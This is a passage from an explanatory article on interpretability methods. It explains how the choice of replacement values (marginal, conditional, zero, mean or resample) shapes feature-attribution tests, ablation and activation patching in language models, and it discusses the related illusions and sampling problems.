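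However, their measure of bias counts some correct behaviour as an error. It compares how often the model predicts each class for complete and for altered inputs. Suppose 60% of patients are healthy and 40% have a tumour. If every scan is blacked out, the best guess is "healthy" for everyone, so the share of "healthy" predictions rises from 60% to 100%. A model that handles missing information perfectly would therefore seem biased. Comparing average probabilities would avoid this, because a perfect model would give each patient a 40% chance of having a tumour.

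### Tests that favour their own replacement rule

A tester who replaces removed features with values from the population, so that each value is realistic on its own, still has to decide whether to draw those values independently of the remaining features or conditionally on them. This decision can determine which attribution scores best.

Take the model f = 3x1 + x2, where both features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. At the input (1, 2) the output is 5. The marginal attributions are 3 and 2, so x1 ranks first. For the conditional ones, knowing x1 = 1 makes the expected value of x2 equal to 0.8, and knowing x2 = 2 makes the expected value of x1 equal to 1.6. This gives v({1}) = 3.8 and v({2}) = 6.8, and therefore

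φ_1 = ½ (3.8 − 0) + ½ (5 − 6.8) = 1

φ_2 = ½ (6.8 − 0) + ½ (5 − 3.8) = 4

Now x2 ranks first. A deletion test removes the top feature of each ranking and checks which output is lower.

| Replacements in the test | Output after removing x1, the marginal choice | Output after removing x2, the conditional choice | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 2 | 3 | Marginal |
| Conditional | 6.8 | 3.8 | Conditional |

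With two features, a deletion test that uses the same value function v as the attribution always agrees with the attribution's ranking. The Shapley formula gives φ_1 − φ_2 = v({1}) − v({2}), and removing one feature leaves the value of the other, so removing the feature with the larger attribution leaves the lower output. With more features this is not guaranteed, because a Shapley value averages over many subsets while a deletion test removes features in a single order. But the test can still be biased, as in the LendingClub experiment, where setting features to their means was bound to favour the marginal ranking.

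A test that uses the same v as the attribution can show whether the software estimated the attributions well, but not whether this v was the right one to use. Sarpong and Commey note that researchers can test the same methods on the same data and still disagree about which one is the most faithful. Differences in how the tests remove features are one likely reason.

Training on masked inputs involves the same choice, though less visibly. The masked sentences keep their true labels, so an accurate model trained on them approximates the conditional value function, like the surrogates described earlier. A deletion test on such a model is therefore close to a conditional test and tends to favour conditional attributions.

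### How far attributions can move

Other tests change the input or the model slightly and check that the attributions stay similar. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove limits on how far they can move. Suppose the model's output changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, and always lies between −B and B. For Shapley values with d features, the first limit is

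change in attributions ≤ 2√d · g · change in input

where both changes are ordinary straight-line distances. For marginal or fixed-baseline replacement, g is L. For conditional replacement, g is L + 2BM, where M limits how quickly the distribution of the unknown features changes with the known ones. M is zero if the features are independent, but can be large if they are strongly correlated. With a correlation of 0.99, changing one normal feature by 0.1 standard deviations moves the expected value of the other by 0.7 times its remaining standard deviation. Conditional attributions can therefore change a lot between two similar people even if the model treats them almost identically.

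For a change in the model, the order is reversed:

change in attributions ≤ 2√d · largest difference between the two models' outputs

The largest difference is taken over all inputs, including impossible ones, with marginal or fixed-baseline replacement, but only over possible inputs with conditional replacement. In the example of two equal coins, the models x1 and x2 agree on both possible inputs but differ by 1 at (1,0), so the limit is 2.83 for marginal attributions and 0 for conditional ones. The actual distance between the two models' marginal attributions at (1,1) is 0.71.

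As this example shows, the limits can be far above the actual change. Lin and colleagues call them conservative because they must cover the worst case over all inputs. The researchers also assume that the averages over replacement values are exact, though they allow for sampling in an appendix. In experiments, they made attributions more stable by training networks with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to reduce L.

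Stability is different from fidelity. A method that assigns zero to every feature for every input is perfectly stable. And if a model treats two similar inputs differently, their attributions should differ too.

### Fidelity gaps between groups

An explanation can also be accurate on average but less accurate for some groups. Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, studied this for LIME, which explains each prediction with a small linear model. They measured fidelity as the share of people for whom the linear model predicts the same class as the original model, and compared this share between an advantaged and a disadvantaged group.

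They simulated 20,000 people and changed one property of the data at a time. The table gives the largest gap they found for a neural network, in percentage points.

| Property of the data | Largest gap |
|---|---|
| Few training rows from the disadvantaged group | 1.6 |
| Training rows that cover only part of that group's range on one feature | 4.5 |
| A feature that relates differently to the outcome in each group | 27.6 |
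| A missing feature that affects the outcome | 1.6 |

Small samples mattered only if the model received group membership as an input. Without that input, the gap stayed near 0.2 points even when the disadvantaged group made up 5% of the training rows.

The 27.6-point gap occurred when the network did not receive group membership. In this simulation the other two features together largely reveal the group, so the network could learn to infer it and apply a different rule to each group. A linear explanation can't represent such a rule, which probably explains the gap. A logistic regression without group membership had a gap of only 0.04 points on the same data, because a linear explanation can easily approximate a linear model. But the logistic regression's accuracy became less equal between the groups as their rules became more different, so its small gap doesn't mean it was better for the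 disadvantaged group.

Results on real census data were less clear. Limiting the training data to men who worked fewer hours increased the gap for models without gender as an input, as in the simulation. For a neural network with gender as an input, the same limit reduced the gap from 2.9 to 0.5 points.

This kind of test compares the explanation and the model only for real people, so strange inputs can't affect the comparison itself, although LIME still fits its linear models to artificial ones. But the test can't detect some wrong explanations. In the example of two equal coins, an explanation that attributes everything to x2 would reproduce every prediction of the model x1 and get a perfect score.

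## Does the problem recur when parts of a neural network are switched off?

Feature attributions and deletion tests replace parts of a model's input. Researchers also replace values inside language models. A language model processes text in layers, which contain neurons and attention heads (units that move information between words). For each text, every neuron or head produces one or more numbers, called its activation. To find out which parts a behaviour depends on, researchers use ablation, which means replacing one part's activation while the model runs and measuring how much the output changes.

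Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, measure a part's importance by how far the model's predictions move, on average, from the original ones when the part's output is replaced. As with input features, the result depends on what replaces it.

| Method | Replacement activation | Counterpart for input features |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | Fixed baseline of zero |
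| Mean ablation | The part's average over many texts | Fixed baseline at the average |
| Resample ablation | The part's activation on another, random text | Marginal draw from the sample |
| Counterfactual ablation | Its activation on the same text with a few key words changed | Closest to a conditional draw |
| Activation patching | Its activation on one chosen text | Value copied from one chosen row |

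*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes activation patching as three runs of a model. The researcher first runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in". In the third run, the researcher uses the Colosseum text again but replaces one activation with the stored one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now outputs "Paris", the part of the model that produced that activation probably matters for recalling the location.

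### Two parts that always agree

Suppose parts a and b always have the same activation, which is 1 on half of all texts and 3 on the other half. A later layer returns a + (a − b)². The squared term is zero on every text, so the output equals a. The table shows what happens when a researcher replaces b.

| Replacement for b | Output when a = 1 | Output when a = 3 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
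| Zero | 2 | 12 | 41 |
| Mean | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Resample | 1 or 5 | 3 or 7 | 8 |
| Conditional on a | 1 | 3 | 0 |

These errors come from the later layer's response to states that no text produces, in which a and b differ. They don't come from lost information, because part b contains no information that a lacks. Resampling uses only values that b actually takes, but half of the resulting combinations of a and b are impossible.

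The conditional draw avoids this but is of little use here. It would also assign zero importance to a, because b reveals a. The same often happens in real networks. Every activation is a fixed function of the text, so the other activations may determine the missing one completely, and a conditional draw then puts back the value that the researcher removed. This seldom happens with a feature such as income, because a person's other features rarely determine it exactly.

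### How much of the effect comes from the replacement

Li and Janson separate two effects of ablation. Deletion removes information about the text, while spoofing inserts information that is false or contradicts the rest of the network. To reduce spoofing, they use optimal ablation, which replaces the activation with the constant that changes the predictions least. They find this constant by gradient descent.

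A replacement drawn independently of the text can't have a lower average error than the best constant, because its average error is an average of the errors of different constants. The best constant also tells the model nothing about the text, so if another independently drawn replacement has a larger effect than the best constant, the excess must come from spoofing.

Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with unfinished sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. For example, if Mary and John visit a shop and John hands over some milk, the missing last word should be "Mary". For the median part of the network, optimal ablation had 11.1% of the effect of zero ablation, 17.7% of the effect of resample ablation and 33.0% of the effect of mean ablation. Most of what the older methods measured was therefore spoofing. They acknowledge that optimal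 ablation doesn't remove all of it. In the earlier example with b, the best constant for b is 2, which still causes an error of 1.

The choice of replacement matters less in some cases. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) switched off five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that seemed important for mathematical word problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, compared with about 6% for five random heads. An effect this large is unlikely to depend on the exact replacement.

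Even zero ablation can refer to different operations. Each attention layer mixes the outputs of its heads before passing them on. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared zeroing a head's output before this mixing with zeroing the same positions afterwards, which removes part of every head's contribution. The effects of the two methods had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

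Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of preparing the run that receives the stored activation. One adds random noise to the model's representation of a key word, and the other swaps the word for a similar one. On GPT-2 small's name task, certain heads normally direct 58% of their attention to the correct name. With noise, they directed 26% to the correct name and 21% to the other. Restoring the earlier heads that normally guide this attention recovered the model's whole preference for the correct name after a word swap, but only about half of it after noise.

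They conclude that noise disrupts the mechanism as well as removing information, and they relate this to the problem with artificial inputs in feature attribution. They recommend word swaps because both texts are then realistic. But the final run still combines activations from two texts, and these may be incompatible.

### The right answer by the wrong route

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily such mismatches arise in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1 around (0,0). Taking the first value from (1,0) and the second from (0,1) gives (1,1), which lies outside the disc. They prove that for most shapes, some swap of this kind gives a point outside the natural region. The exception is a box with sides parallel to the axes, because it contains every combination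 of individually possible values.

Moving activations outside the region that natural inputs produce is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But it can also activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a small network with two class-B inputs and shift the activations of both by the difference between the average activations of classes A and B. The network then assigns both inputs to class A, one through a neuron that no natural input activates and the other through a neuron that a natural class-A input also activates.

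One proposed check for hidden pathways moves the shifted activations to the nearest point between natural class-A activations. The first input then no longer counts as class A, and the check's proponents take this as confirmation. But the second input stops counting as class A too, so the check also rejects the case that uses an ordinary neuron.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found a related problem with patching only one direction, meaning one weighted combination of activations. Their example turns an input x into three activations, (x, 0, x), and returns the third plus twice the second, which equals x. The first activation has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero.

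Patching the sum of the first two activations from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the sum to 5 and leaves their difference at 1, so the activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as for x = 5. A researcher could conclude that this direction carries the input to the output, although the second activation normally does nothing.

Researchers looked for where GPT-2 small stores the order of the two names. Patching all the neurons in one layer strengthened the model's preference for the correct name by 8%, but patching a single direction in that layer, found by optimisation, weakened the preference by 46.7%. When they removed the component of this direction that later layers ignore, patching weakened the preference by only 13.5%.

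Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test also rejects good explanations. In the three-activation example, the third activation does carry the input, yet the patched output drops from 5 to 1.8 when they remove the component that the output ignores. A standard patch would also rescale the remaining direction to length 1, which they don't do. With rescaling, the output is 5 again. The misleading direction also gives 5, because the output depends on only one combination of the activations and so the remaining direction is the same in both cases. The test therefore can't distinguish the two in this network.

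Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had already addressed this objection, arguing that several parts of the model may share a signal, so one part can matter even if it doesn't change the answer by itself.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) studied how to detect wrong routes by adding some to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. These pathways were inactive on all the test sentences but could become active when a researcher altered an activation. Liu and Chen could tell which of 1,405,500 interventions depended on the pathways by switching them off again.

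The distance between an altered activation and natural ones was a poor indicator that a successful intervention needed a planted pathway. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", each pair contained one successful intervention that needed such a pathway and one that didn't. Under two common distance measures, the one that needed it was farther from natural activations in only 21% to 46% of pairs, depending on the model and type of pathway. Random guessing would be right in 50%.

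A better test restricts every later neuron to its normal range and measures how much of the model's preference for its answer disappears. It ranked the pairs correctly 82% to 100% of the time when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, it was correct 39% to 70% of the time in the three larger models. Checking one value at a time misses these combinations, just as it misses impossible inputs made up of ordinary feature values, because each value is normal on its own.

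In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on neurons outside their normal range, which suggests that this kind of hidden pathway rarely explains their success. But in the models with planted pathways, the same check caught at most 2.6% of the cases in which each neuron's value was normal and only the combination was unnatural, so it can't show that such cases are rare.

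The risk is greater when an optimiser searches for a direction that produces the desired answer. With planted pathways that pushed neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of the optimiser's successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on those pathways. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim being made. Such a direction may be good enough for someone who only wants to control the output, but it is weak evidence that the model normally works this way.

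### Explanations that depend on the texts

Researchers also explain a neuron by reading the texts that activate it most, which raises the problem of unsampled inputs. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this for BERT, an earlier language model, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. The sentences that most activated neuron 221 varied by source. Those from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs; those from Wikipedia began with dates; and those from novels described people taking out objects such as documents or a walkie-talkie.

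The researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets. Each dataset covered a different region of BERT's activations, so a neuron's strongest examples came from a different region in each dataset. Nearby activations tend to belong to similar sentences, which makes almost any selection look meaningful. Annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons and 82% of the sets for random directions.

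Newer work often studies the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a layer's activations using a few active features at a time. A language model then labels each feature from the examples that activate it most strongly. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested such labels for Gemma-3-27B with 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Features whose labels described a sentence's content failed to respond to the Serbian version up to four times as often as they failed to respond to an English paraphrase.

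Karne selected features that responded to both the English original and a Russian paraphrase, and this selection exaggerates this difference. It doesn't affect a comparison between the Cyrillic and Latin versions of the Serbian text, which are exact transliterations of each other. Features missed the Cyrillic version up to 1.35 times as often as the Latin one.

Labels can stay accurate on new data. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that labels based on one collection of chatbot conversations were about equally accurate on three very different datasets. It tested features that were active in more than 10% of the texts, so the result may not apply to rare ones.

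### When more data are easy to get

Sampling error is easier to reduce here than with input features, because anyone who can run a language model can write another sentence and record its activations, whereas an analyst with data on 442 diabetes patients can't create another real patient. *From Input to Output* (2026) used new text to correct the evidence for a feature. The stored examples of texts that activate the feature didn't include the programming keyword "endforeach". But when the researchers tried many words in six short templates, "endforeach" activated the feature most strongly in five templates and second most strongly in the sixth.

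Failing to find a text that produces an internal state doesn't prove that the state is impossible, because no one can try every text. The same is true of combinations of features. Collecting more data also doesn't settle which texts to use. For example, a million more Quora questions might not have revealed neuron 221's response to dates.

The same distinction appears in research on circuits, the sets of parts that together perform a task. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found that small changes in the data could produce very different circuits. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) developed a method that makes circuits much more stable across batches of similar prompts. Rewording the prompts still changed the circuit, which they attribute to the model using different parts for different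 wordings. If so, a larger sample of one wording gives a more precise answer about that wording only.
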